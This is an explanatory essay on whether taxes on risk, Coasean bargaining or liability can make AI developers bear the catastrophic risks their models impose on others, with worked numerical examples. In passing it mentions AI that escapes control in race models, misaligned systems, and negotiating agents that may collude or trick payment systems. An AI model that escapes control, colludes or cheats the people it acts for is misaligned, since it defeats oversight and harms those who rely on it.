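# Bargaining and Taxation as Remedies for the Risks That AI Developers Impose on Others

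## Externalities and the two classic remedies

Companies that train powerful AI models keep the profit those models bring in, but if a model caused a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product and had no say in its release. Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a decision and is not included in the price the decision-maker faces. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou wanted governments to tax activities that harm outsiders. Ronald Coase answered in 1960 that the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it could, under certain conditions, settle the matter by bargaining. Some writers on AI policy have drawn on both ideas, while others would rather make developers pay damages after a harm or ban the riskiest work.

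The law professor Gabriel Weil uses driving to work to illustrate externalities in a podcast interview about AI risk, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Someone deciding whether to drive, cycle or walk weighs money, time and health, and mostly chooses sensibly because those costs and benefits are their own. But other people breathe most of the exhaust fumes, and the driver pays nothing for that. Suppose a trip is worth $3 to the driver after fuel and time, and the fumes do $4 of harm spread thinly over a whole town. The driver still makes the trip, and the town, including the driver, is $1 worse off.

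### Pigou's tax

Pigou analysed externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), before the word came into use. He compared what an extra unit of investment earns for the investor with what it yields for society as a whole. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer incidentally helps or hurts somebody else. His examples of harm include a landowner whose game rabbits overrun the farm next door, a factory that spoils a residential street, and motor cars that wear out the roads. An example of a benefit is a lamp at a private front door that also lights the pavement.

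Pigou saw that changing the contract between seller and customer would not help here, because the injured person is not a party to it. The state, however, can tax activities that harm others without compensating them, and subsidise activities that benefit others without being paid for it. He pointed to the special taxes that most countries put on alcohol, and to the British duty on petrol, which paid for road repairs.

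Pigou was vague about how large such a tax should be. Later economists settled on a precise rule, and a Pigouvian tax now means a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. A $4 charge on the drive to work would stop a trip worth $3 to the driver but not one worth $10. This works even if the driver doesn't care about the harm to others. The tax authority has to know the harm, but not what each trip is worth, because the driver works that out.

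### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) thought economists had misdescribed the problem by asking how to restrain the person doing the harm, because restraining that person is also a harm. "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm," he wrote. One of his cases was a Victorian lawsuit. A London confectioner had run two large mortars for decades when a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen and found that the noise stopped him from listening to his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the nuisance depended on both the machinery and the consulting room, and that a ruling for either man would harm the other.

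The claim surprised other economists. Before writing the article, Coase defended it one evening at the house of Aaron Director, editor of the *Journal of Law and Economics*, in front of Milton Friedman, George Stigler and more than a dozen others. Stigler later described a vote of twenty to one for Pigou at the start and twenty-one to none for Coase at the end. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), nobody actually voted, though Coase agreed that the story reflected the mood.

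An argument about bargaining won them over. Coase illustrated it with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. He supposed that one steer destroys $1 of crops a year, two steers $3 and three steers $6. A fence would cost $9, so nobody builds one for three steers or fewer. He did not say what the cattle earn, so suppose that the pasture feeds at most three and that the rancher's profit is as follows.

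| Steers | Rancher's profit | Farmer's crop loss | Profit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| 2 | $9 | $3 | $6 |
| 3 | $11 | $6 | $5 |

A herd of two steers is best for the pair as a whole, but left to himself the rancher keeps three, because the third still earns him $2.

If the rancher and the farmer can bargain at no cost, the herd will be two steers whatever the entitlement, which is the legal starting point that either lets the rancher's cattle roam or lets the farmer forbid it. If the cattle may roam, removing the third steer saves the farmer $3 and loses the rancher only $2, so the farmer might pay him $2.50 to remove it. If the farmer may forbid cattle, the rancher has to buy permission. Two steers earn him $9 and do $3 of damage, so he might pay $5 to keep them. He will not get permission for a third, because it is worth $2 to him and would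 cost the farmer $3.

The entitlement still makes a large difference to how much money each of them ends up with. At these prices, the rancher ends the year $11.50 ahead if he holds it and $4 ahead if the farmer does. But the number of cattle on the land and the joint gain of $6 are the same either way.

Now suppose that meeting, drawing up a contract and sending someone to count the steers costs $7. Coase's followers call these transaction costs: the costs of finding the parties to a deal, negotiating it, checking it and enforcing it. If the rancher has the right to let his cattle roam, a deal would raise the joint result by only $1, from $5 to $6, so no deal is made and the herd stays at three. If the farmer has the right to forbid cattle, a deal would add $6, which is still less than it costs, so there are no cattle. The size of the herd now depends on who holds the right, and neither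 rule gives the best herd. In this example, letting the cattle roam gives the better joint result, though heavier crop damage would reverse that.

A Pigouvian tax would avoid the obstacle. If the government charges the rancher $1 for the first steer, another $2 for the second and another $3 for the third, he stops at two without negotiating with the farmer. Coase objected that running a tax also costs money, and he insisted that doing nothing be considered as an option. If the tax here cost more than $1 a year to run, leaving the three steers alone would be better than taxing them.

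Coase's other objection follows from the idea that both parties contribute to a harm. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A $100 tax would lead the owner to install a $90 filter, even if the neighbours could have avoided the smoke for $40 by moving or taking precautions. Coase concluded that the neighbours would need to be taxed too, and he could not imagine how anyone would collect the information to do it properly. This is a good objection for local smoke, but it seems much weaker for a worldwide catastrophe, which nobody can avoid by moving.

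### What the bargaining result needs

Stigler named the bargaining result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. It has no agreed wording, and Medema counts dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent with one another. In the version he defends, rational people with zero transaction costs will reach an efficient result whoever holds the entitlement. They will reach the same result either way, as with the two steers, only if their tastes also fit a rather restrictive pattern and shortage of money does not limit what they can offer.

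The condition about money matters because a farmer who has to buy protection can pay no more than he has, while a farmer with the right to refuse can ask any price. The difference hardly affects the outcome for crops. But when health or life is at stake, people may demand far more to accept a danger than they could pay to remove it, and then who holds the right changes the outcome even without transaction costs.

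Private information can also prevent a bargain. The rancher knows that his third steer earns him $2, but the farmer does not. If the rancher holds out for $4, the farmer, who would pay at most $3, walks away from a deal that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an indivisible good is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient result. Medema, who is sympathetic to the Coase theorem, concludes that it requires everyone to know everyone else's preferences.

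Defenders of the theorem sometimes reply that hidden information is a transaction cost, so there would be no bluffing in a world without transaction costs. But the theorem is false if transaction costs include only meetings and paperwork, and true more or less by definition if they include every obstacle to a deal.

Coase never thought these conditions described real life. In the 1960 article he called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and said that finding the other party, negotiating and inspecting are often expensive enough to prevent deals. The bargaining argument takes up 14 of the article's 44 pages. His Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), describes the theorem as a "stepping stone" towards studying economies where transactions have costs. He hoped to persuade economists to leave the world of zero transaction costs, and Pollock's *Coase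 on Being Misunderstood* quotes his remark about people who call that world Coasian: "Nothing could be further from the truth."

Coase believed that economists overrate government regulation, but he also wrote that regulation is especially likely to help where a harm affects a large number of people, as smoke usually does, because private deals among so many are expensive. He asked for a comparison of real arrangements, each with its own costs. His work therefore does not prove that AI developers and the public can be left to settle these risks between themselves.

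### The AI case in numbers

Weil, who favours liability law over taxes for AI, illustrates how far a developer's interests can differ from everyone else's. In his example, a company can release a model that has a 50% chance of earning it $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He says the bet is good for the company and bad for the world, and the arithmetic supports this.

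The company's expected gain is half of $100 billion, or $50 billion. Economists put a dollar value on loss of life using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay, judging by their choices, to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. US regulators use roughly that figure, according to Weil's interviewer, Daniel Filan. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of death is a $10 loss to each person exposed. The release exposes eight billion people, so the expected loss is $80 billion, and the world is $30 billion worse off on average.

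The company counts only its own losses. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion, a plausible figure given that a stock-market listing could value the AI developer Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Destroying the world would destroy the company, but a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of only $1 million. Its owners and staff would die too, as Weil notes, which adds $100,000 if there are 10,000 of them. The company therefore weighs $50 billion against about $1.1 million, and a rational board that fully understood the danger would go ahead.

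The probability and the value of a life are both illustrative assumptions, and halving the risk would reverse the result. Weil's one-in-a-million figure doesn't describe any actual model, and it is far smaller than some estimates for AI as a whole. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The $10 million value of a life is an American figure applied to the whole world. The calculation also omits the possibly large benefit to customers beyond the price they pay and, on the harm side, all the people who would never be born.

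At these figures, either remedy would stop the release if it worked perfectly. A risk tax, meaning a Pigouvian tax based on the expected catastrophic harm a model adds, would come to $80 billion. The developer would then expect to lose $30 billion, so it would either hold the model back or make it safer. Halving the risk would halve the tax and leave an expected profit of $10 billion, less the cost of the safety work.

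Coasean bargaining, a private deal between those who cause a harm and those who suffer it, leads to the same outcome whichever side holds the legal right, provided that bargaining costs nothing. If the public has the right to forbid the release, the developer would have to pay $80 billion for permission worth $50 billion to it, so it would not release the model. If the developer has the right to release the model, eight billion people could pay it not to, and any payment between $6.25 and $10 per person would leave both sides better off. But the total gain from that deal is $30 billion, or $3.75 per person. If finding those people, agreeing terms with them, collecting the money and checking that the model stays unreleased cost more than that, there would be no deal, and the developer would release the model.

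## The case for bargaining

AI might make such deals easier to make. In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines everyone having a personal AI agent that negotiates for them with other people's agents over noise, traffic, pollution and building work. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1986 that externalities are the norm in any economy where people lack information. Krier agrees, but he objects to the rules that governments have long imposed from above to deal with them. Following Friedrich Hayek, he thinks a central authority can't know what people on the spot know. City planners don't know a household's reasons for choosing its home, for example, and a rule written without that knowledge treats a trivial nuisance and an unbearable one alike.

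The people who do know could settle matters themselves, and sometimes they have. Krier cites Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that run shared fisheries and forests by their own rules. He thinks such arrangements are rare because of transaction costs, since nobody hires a lawyer to negotiate over a neighbour's leaf blower. On this account, governments took over because bargaining was too expensive, and that reason weakens if software can do for pennies the legal work that costs $10,000 today.

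### How the agents would bargain

Krier's main example is a delivery truck. A family on its route has a child with asthma, and the family's agent has learned from their conversations and habits how much they mind diesel fumes. This agent and the neighbours' agents each post a price for entering the street. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour, then either pays this "clean air fee" or reroutes the truck.

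Krier gives no figures, so suppose that 20 households live on the street. Nineteen of them would put up with the truck for 10 cents each, while the family wants $3 when the child is at home and 10 cents when the child is at school. A detour costs the truck $4. In the evening the households' combined price is $4.90, so the truck takes the detour. At noon it is $2, so the truck pays and drives through. A ban would have stopped the harmless noon trip, and having no rule would have allowed the harmful evening one. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs a fast route to hospital, Krier expects the agents to drop the price to zero, or even to pay her.

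A lawsuit over sums this small would cost far more than the fee. Krier proposes automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised, backed by reputation systems that penalize cheaters in later dealings. One reader on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objected that a more powerful agent might trick the payment system. Krier would still turn to the courts if a company refused to pay.

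When a harm affects many people, they need to bargain as a group. If a factory wanted to raise its emissions, the AI agents of 10,000 residents could find one another almost instantly and ask for a single price on behalf of them all. Coase thought regulation was especially likely to help in such cases because they involve so many people. Krier thinks agents remove much of the difficulty, though he was more cautious in a 2026 episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. He called negotiation at very low cost "a big assumption" and said that even bargaining over noisy parties would take a while, since city councils are slow to adopt anything.

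### What economists expect of agents

In *The Coasean Singularity*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, which AI agents could potentially replace very cheaply. They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay human go-betweens, as in house sales and job searches. An agent can also run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because its owner's time no longer limits them.

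Shahidi and colleagues don't conclude that markets will therefore work well, because low transaction costs can create an externality of their own. If applying for a job takes almost no time or money, employers receive too many applications, and each new one makes the problem worse for everybody else. The remedies they discuss include charges, such as a fee per post on social media, and a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners bill AI agents for reading their pages, which they describe as Pigouvian logic. They leave the net effect on people's welfare as an empirical question.

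They also think it is hard to describe a person's preferences to an agent. Someone selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small errors in describing them add up. Putting a price on a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is surely harder still, because nobody has ever bought or sold such a risk.

There is some experimental evidence on whether agents can make binding deals. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI agents played a board game in which players often need each other's coloured chips to reach the goal. In one version, an agent could promise to supply chips for its partner's later moves and then break the promise. Agents could also negotiate automatically enforced contracts before the first move. Under one type of contract, an agent that could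 not hand over a promised chip scored zero. Contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading, but agents did poorly on boards where only one player could finish alone. An AI developer with the right to release its model resembles the player who needs no help, since it can expect its $50 billion without any deal.

Lower transaction costs may not be enough to make bargaining work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI, and considers giving each worker a bargaining agent. Laid-off workers spend less, and the lost sales fall on every firm in the market. Suppose that replacing one worker saves a firm $30 a day but costs ten competing firms, including that one, $50 a day in total sales. The firm that automates loses only $5 of those sales and comes out $25 ahead, while the ten firms together are $20 worse off. The worker's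 agent might win severance pay, but most of the lost sales would still fall on the other nine firms. The firms could all promise to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and none can see how far the others have automated. The paper concludes that the obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs, and that of the policies it examines, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem.

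Agents with access to company records might at least help the firms check on one another, but each firm would still be tempted to stay out of the agreement and benefit from the others' restraint. AI developers have a similar problem, because a developer that accepts money to hold back a model may see a rival release its own.

### Holdouts, unequal wealth and starting rights

Krier takes up three objections that would arise even if agents worked as he hopes. In his example of the first, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building needs every nearby homeowner to agree, and one of them could demand an absurd sum. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that homeowners then do best by entering their true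 figures, because an inflated one can prevent the deal but can't raise the payout.

A common price doesn't entirely remove the incentive to overstate. Krier does not explain how the software sets the price, but if every owner must agree, it has to be at least the highest figure anyone enters. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000. The price is then $50,000 each, or $150,000 in all. The first owner gains nothing by entering $15,000. But if the third enters $60,000, all three receive $60,000, provided the developer will pay $180,000. The owner with the highest figure can therefore gain by padding it, and owners don't know beforehand who that will be.

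Krier has two further measures against people who name absurd prices. One is a fee modelled on the Harberger tax, which owners pay regularly as a percentage of the value they claim. At a rate of 1% a year, someone who claims that a $1 million house is worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year instead of $10,000. The other would make any group that vetoes a project reimburse the wider public for what it loses, such as the benefit of lower rents. The bargaining club can be voluntary, as Krier wants, but it's hard to see how these two measures could be. A determined holdout would never sign up for them, so some authority would have to impose them and set the rates, much as it would with a Pigouvian tax.

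Krier addresses unequal wealth by comparing agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until agents are as cheap as phones, he proposes that governments or charities give poorer people "agent vouchers", much as the state provides public defenders, or give everyone a basic allowance of computing power.

The evidence so far suggests that the quality of the model matters. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel simulated markets, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so those who did worse seem not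 to have noticed. Asked about the experiment on the podcast, Krier guessed that the advantage of better models would level off but said he had no data.

Some owners would still be richer than others even if their agents were identical. Krier concedes that a poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs the cash. Krier would therefore replace money with votes for some community decisions, giving each person equal weight.

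Krier also accepts that agents cannot decide who starts with the entitlement, for example whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He regards this as a collective choice, and proposes starting with the rights that centuries of law have produced and amending them through democratic politics. On the podcast he suggested that the right could change hands at an 11 pm curfew, so that the neighbour who wants quiet pays for it before 11 and the one holding the party pays afterwards.

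For AI, starting from existing rights would not be neutral, because wherever the law lets a company release a model without the public's consent, the public would be the side that has to pay.

### Krier's exception for catastrophe

Krier accepts the likely objection that his scheme does nothing about biological or nuclear weapons, since someone who wants to release a pathogen is not going to negotiate. He argues that protecting people from violence is the state's job, and that the agents depend on the state anyway to enforce their contracts. He also imagines a "recipe for ruin", such as an easy way to make nuclear weapons, that would let a single actor threaten civilisation. "This is not an externality to be bargained over!" he writes. He thinks the state should impose an absolute ban on actions that create catastrophic risks. Agents might help the state to act faster, but they would not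 negotiate a price for those risks.

He took a similar position with DeepMind colleagues in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025). The paper considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from many weaker agents working together, and proposes markets with carefully designed rules as the first of four layers of protection. The others are safety work on each agent, monitoring and regulation. He and his colleagues doubt that any single measure would be enough.

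Krier's examples involve people who intend harm or who could cause it alone. His point about people who won't negotiate does not apply to a company that releases a useful model with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, because the company wants money and will listen to offers. He also says that some harms have no price, but that is less obvious for a small risk of such a harm. People accept a slightly higher chance of death when they take dangerous work for better pay. A risk to everyone is harder to bargain over, because those who agree to it would also expose those who refuse and people not yet born.

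Krier's rule, read literally, also covers this company, because its release creates a catastrophic risk. But he sets no minimum probability for a risk to count, and without one the rule would forbid any model that could conceivably lead to disaster.

### Would defining rights be enough?

Jeffrey Wernick made a related argument in August 2026. In *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards*, he wrote that the harms of AI "are unpriced because the rights are undefined". He relies on Coase's remark that people cannot trade rights until the law establishes who holds them. His main example is personal data, which AI companies get for free because nobody has legal title to it.

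Wernick would make personal data property under American law. He would also end the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for records they hand to a company, and abolish Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Courts could then price harms case by case, and companies would have to buy data at a price its owners accept. He prefers this to a regulator because he expects the industry to capture any agency that oversees it. Millions of tiny negotiations would be costly, but he notes that copyright already handles this problem through collecting societies, which license works in bulk and share out the fees.

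Copyright gives his argument some support. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, including one with News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. The parties signed these deals while courts were still deciding whether training on copyrighted work needs a licence, so even a disputed right can support a market. Large publishers have gained more from this market than individual authors have. Jurcys and Fenwick propose giving authors AI agents to negotiate for them. The agents would be supervised, because Jurcys and Fenwick expect them to sometimes collude or fail to coordinate.

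The argument applies only partly to catastrophes. The law already forbids killing people, but it rarely gives anyone a right not to face a small chance of death from someone else's lawful business. If people had that right against AI developers, a developer would need to buy their permission before a risky release. Wernick is right that the law has to settle whether people have this right before any bargaining starts.

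But personal data and books can be licensed separately. An author can refuse to license a novel, and the company can train its model on other books. Nobody can opt out of a worldwide catastrophe while others accept the risk for a fee. If the release needs everyone's permission, any one of eight billion people can block it. If it needs fewer people's permission, some people will bear a risk they refused, and somebody has to decide how many refusals to override. Collecting societies do not solve this, because their members choose to join. Courts could not work out the price of extinction case by case either, because no one would be left to sue.

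A government could act on everyone's behalf and sell the developer permission to impose the risk. If the price equaled the expected loss to the people exposed, the developer would pay the same amount as under a risk tax.

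## The case for a tax on risk

Under a tax, the government sets the price of the danger, and each developer decides whether to pay it or make its model safer. The ideal risk tax has a short formula:

risk tax = added probability of catastrophe × loss to other people if it happens

The added probability is the model's marginal catastrophic risk, the change in the probability of catastrophe from training or releasing that model, given everything else that exists. If a model already on the market would help a terrorist just as much, a new one adds little danger and its developer should owe little. The formula leaves out the developer's own loss because the developer already has a reason to avoid it.

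When a model is dangerous in more than one way, the tax is the sum of the charges for each danger. For example, a model might have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the charge is $80 billion for the first danger and $1 billion for the second, so the tax is $81 billion.

These sums, though they look enormous, follow from the value that US agencies already put on a life. The economics paper *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* cites a 2020 estimate by Hall, Jones and Klenow that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid-19. Actual spending on fighting the disease was about 4%. By comparison, $80 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output.

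### Two developers, one price

Economists like prices because safety costs some companies much more than others. Suppose two developers each have a very profitable model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Removing the risk would cost Developer A $10 billion and Developer B $100 billion. The government can either tax the risk at $80 billion or order both companies to remove it.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Both |
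|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing the risk | $10 billion | $100 billion | $110 billion |
| Expected harm to others | $80 billion | $80 billion | $160 billion |
| Choice under the tax | Removes the risk | Pays the tax | |
| Net gain to the world from the tax | $70 billion | $0 | $70 billion |
| Net gain to the world from an order | $70 billion | –$20 billion | $50 billion |

The last two rows exclude the $80 billion that Developer B pays, because it moves from the company to the public with no net gain or loss to the world.

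The order leaves the world safer, since it removes both risks and the tax removes only one. The argument for the tax is that $100 billion could do more good elsewhere. A one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If other safety measures, such as better roads or vaccines, save a life for every $10 million, $100 billion would prevent 10,000 deaths.

A regulator who knew both costs could do as well as the tax by ordering only Developer A to act. But the companies know their costs much better than the regulator does, and a company that hopes to escape an order has a reason to exaggerate its costs. Under the tax, the regulator doesn't have to ask about costs, because Developer A will compare $10 billion with $80 billion itself and do the work.

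The tax also gives Developer B a reason to keep looking for improvements. If B could halve its risk by spending $15 billion, it would do so to cut its tax by $40 billion. Under an order, a company that has already complied gains nothing by reducing its risk further.

The case for a tax assumes that the government knows how large the risk is. If it knows that a precaution is cheap and useful but not how much risk would remain afterwards, requiring everyone to take the precaution may be better than a tax.

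### Why sharing the danger is not enough

A race can remove a developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would harm the developer itself. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why with a model of two rivals competing to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. The first to release it takes nearly the whole market, but if the AI escapes control, both rivals suffer the same loss.

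Suppose the winner would earn $100 billion, and a release costs $50 billion and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each rival $1 trillion. The rival that goes first can expect to earn $90 billion, spend $50 billion and lose $100 billion to disaster, a total of –$60 billion. The one that waits earns nothing and faces the same danger, so its total is –$100 billion. Both would be better off if nobody released the AI, but each does $40 billion better by going first than by waiting. If the disaster were ten times as costly, both totals would fall by $900 billion and going first would still be $40 billion better.

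A tax changes the choice between releasing the AI and waiting because only the rival that releases it pays. Here any tax above $40 billion would make waiting the better choice, and the expected harm to the other rival alone would justify a tax of $100 billion. A racing developer also ignores its own share of the disaster, so strictly the tax should cover that too, but this would add very little when billions of other people are in danger.

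Tan's result depends on each developer believing that its rival would release an AI as dangerous as its own. Tan finds that if a developer thinks its own AI is safer, it hurries more when the potential disaster is worse, because it wants to beat its careless rival. A tax could weaken that motive by charging the careless rival more, if the government could tell which developer was careless.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a larger industry whose firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though the expected value to them of reaching AGI is negative. The economists find that policies such as mergers, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances.

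Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no laboratory can solve the problem by restraining itself. He said in the Council's podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that Google could close its whole AI effort tomorrow and there would still be plenty of AI progress. He thinks only governments can slow all the competitors, and that the United States and China would probably have to agree on it. The rivals in Tan's model are countries, so a tax imposed by one would not bind the other.

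### What people have proposed

Mallaby and his colleague Sebastian Elbaum proposed a "risk tax" on AI laboratories in *The AI Trilemma*, a February 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In the podcast Mallaby also called for a federal authority that would test the most advanced models before release, much as regulators test new drugs, and block any that gave advice on building a bioweapon. The two could work together, since the tests would produce some of the information needed for the tax. But paying the tax would not allow a developer to release a model that had failed the tests.

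Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a version of the tax that needs no government, because no government has authority over every laboratory in the race. An independent matchmaker would help laboratories share data and computing power. Such deals bring AGI closer and leave less time for safety research, so the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the extra probability of disaster multiplied by the damage. It would spend the money on research into keeping AI under control and exclude laboratories that made deals without telling it from later ones.

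Joining would be voluntary, which limits the fee. Laboratories will pay it only if it is less than both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperation far exceed any reasonable fee. But if one deal added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the correct fee would be $80 billion, and most laboratories would surely make their own arrangements or do without. Kapelko also proves that the scheme can backfire, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. If too much of the money goes to such research, adding more deals doesn't help.

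Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler formula in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They would tax each AI system T = R × M, where R is its revenue and M is its misalignment, from 0 for a perfectly aligned system to 1 for a completely misaligned one, which would owe all its revenue. To measure M, they would ask a representative sample of humanity to write and vote on statements about the future they want, then estimate how well the AI's likely effects match the answers. A system with $10 billion in revenue and a misalignment of 0.2 would owe $2 billion, so its developer would spend up to $1 billion to lower the score to 0.1.

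The tax uses revenue to measure the size of a system's effect on the world, which is only a rough guide to expected harm. Suppose two systems each earn $10 billion and score 0.2 for misalignment, one because many people dislike what it does to family life and the other because it might help someone build a weapon. The tax on each is $2 billion, even if the second has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and the ideal tax on it is $80 billion. Konya and colleagues suggest that the tax could rise faster as misalignment gets worse, but this would help only if the score reflected the danger.

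They exclude superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from the formula. The cost to others of a misaligned superintelligence might tend towards infinity, they write, and they don't know what form an infinite tax should take. They also suggest licensing AGI, so that releasing a misaligned system would be a crime that could carry a prison sentence. They warn that both the tax and licensing could miss governments' own projects and open-source groups that aren't trying to make a profit.

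### Easy taxes and hard ones

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three purposes for taxing AI. A tax can correct harmful activity by putting a price on it, redistribute money to people who bear the costs of AI, or pay for oversight. The third purpose matters because public budgets for oversight are small. In the 2026 financial year, Congress gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at most $10 million. But correcting harm and raising money can conflict. In the earlier example, Developer A removes its risk and pays no tax, so an agency funded by the tax would lose income whenever developers reduced their risk.

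Faivre and Cen think taxes are easier to run than new regulators. Governments already collect and audit taxes, companies already employ accountants, and a small firm would not need a specialist compliance team. In the United States, tax bills can also pass the Senate by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Virginia lawmakers have already approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use.

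These advantages belong mainly to taxes on things that appear in a company's records. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity, carbon emissions and computing operations among the possible targets of a Pigouvian tax on AI. Tax inspectors can check a company's electricity bill, but not whether its AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. A tax on risk itself would therefore also need expert evaluators, which would remove much of the administrative saving unless some easily measured quantity tracks the risk.

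Faivre and Cen classify catastrophic risk as an externality and say that the fear of catastrophe itself harms people, even if nothing happens. But they describe the probabilities and the expected harm as inherently speculative. One response, from the researcher Cristian Trout, is a government insurance scheme whose fees depend on experts' estimates of the risk.

For the dangers of large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits instead. They acknowledge that such a tax doesn't price any particular harm. Weil's imaginary company expects to make $50 billion. It would still go ahead if the government took half of that, but an $80 billion risk tax would stop it. A profits tax can pay for oversight or compensation, but it gives the company little reason to make the model safer.

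### Rewarding safety work

Pigou also recommended subsidies, and some American proposals would reward safety work without taxing danger. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and keep a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities.

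In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue for a tax credit for safety research because the US government resists anything that would slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals. By their estimate, laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. A credit would make safety research more profitable without making other research less profitable. They also propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work, which comes closer to a penalty.

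A credit alone would probably do little about a risk that falls almost entirely on other people. With a 25% credit, Developer A's safety work would cost it $7.5 billion instead of $10 billion. If its own expected loss from a catastrophe were about $1 million, as in the example of Weil's company, it would still save money by skipping the work. The government would have to cover nearly the whole cost to make the work worthwhile for the developer. Credits look more useful for research that companies already have some commercial reason to do, such as protecting their models from theft.

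### Paying the tax and carrying on

Critics object that companies may treat a tax as a fee and continue the harm. Faivre and Cen accept that this can happen, and that paying might even make a company feel entitled to continue. They call the freedom to continue both a strength and a weakness of taxes, since banning an activity may be too strong a response.

Economists who favour the tax would argue that a correct price should let a developer release a risky model when removing the risk would cost more than the tax. In their view, the world is better off if Developer B pays $80 billion and releases a model that still carries the risk than if B spends $100 billion removing it. A company that expected to earn less than the tax would not release its model at all.

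This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that nobody may sell permission to endanger everyone. Faivre and Cen take a similar view of privacy and discrimination, where a price might suggest that some amount of violation is acceptable. Governments accept small risks to life when they build roads or approve medicines, but the people on those roads can usually expect some benefit. A payment to one country's treasury does nothing for people elsewhere who share the danger, so a fair version of the tax would have to spend much of the money abroad.

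The reply also fails if the price is wrong. If the government underestimates the risk tenfold and charges $8 billion, Developer A pays the tax rather than spend $10 billion on safety, Developer B pays too, and the world loses the whole $70 billion gain. If the government overestimates the risk and charges $120 billion, both developers remove the risk, as long as their models are still worth releasing, and the gain is the same $50 billion as under an order.

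## The case for liability after harm

A developer can also pay for a risk after it causes harm instead of before. Suppose an AI system that orders hospital supplies has a 1% chance of failing and doing $500 million of damage. A government that taxed this risk correctly would charge $5 million, but it would need to know the 1% figure. Under a liability rule, the developer pays nothing if the system works and $500 million if it fails, which also averages $5 million. Under either rule, a developer that could prevent the failure for $3 million would save money by doing so. But with liability the government doesn't have to estimate the risk in advance, because a court measures the damage after it happens.

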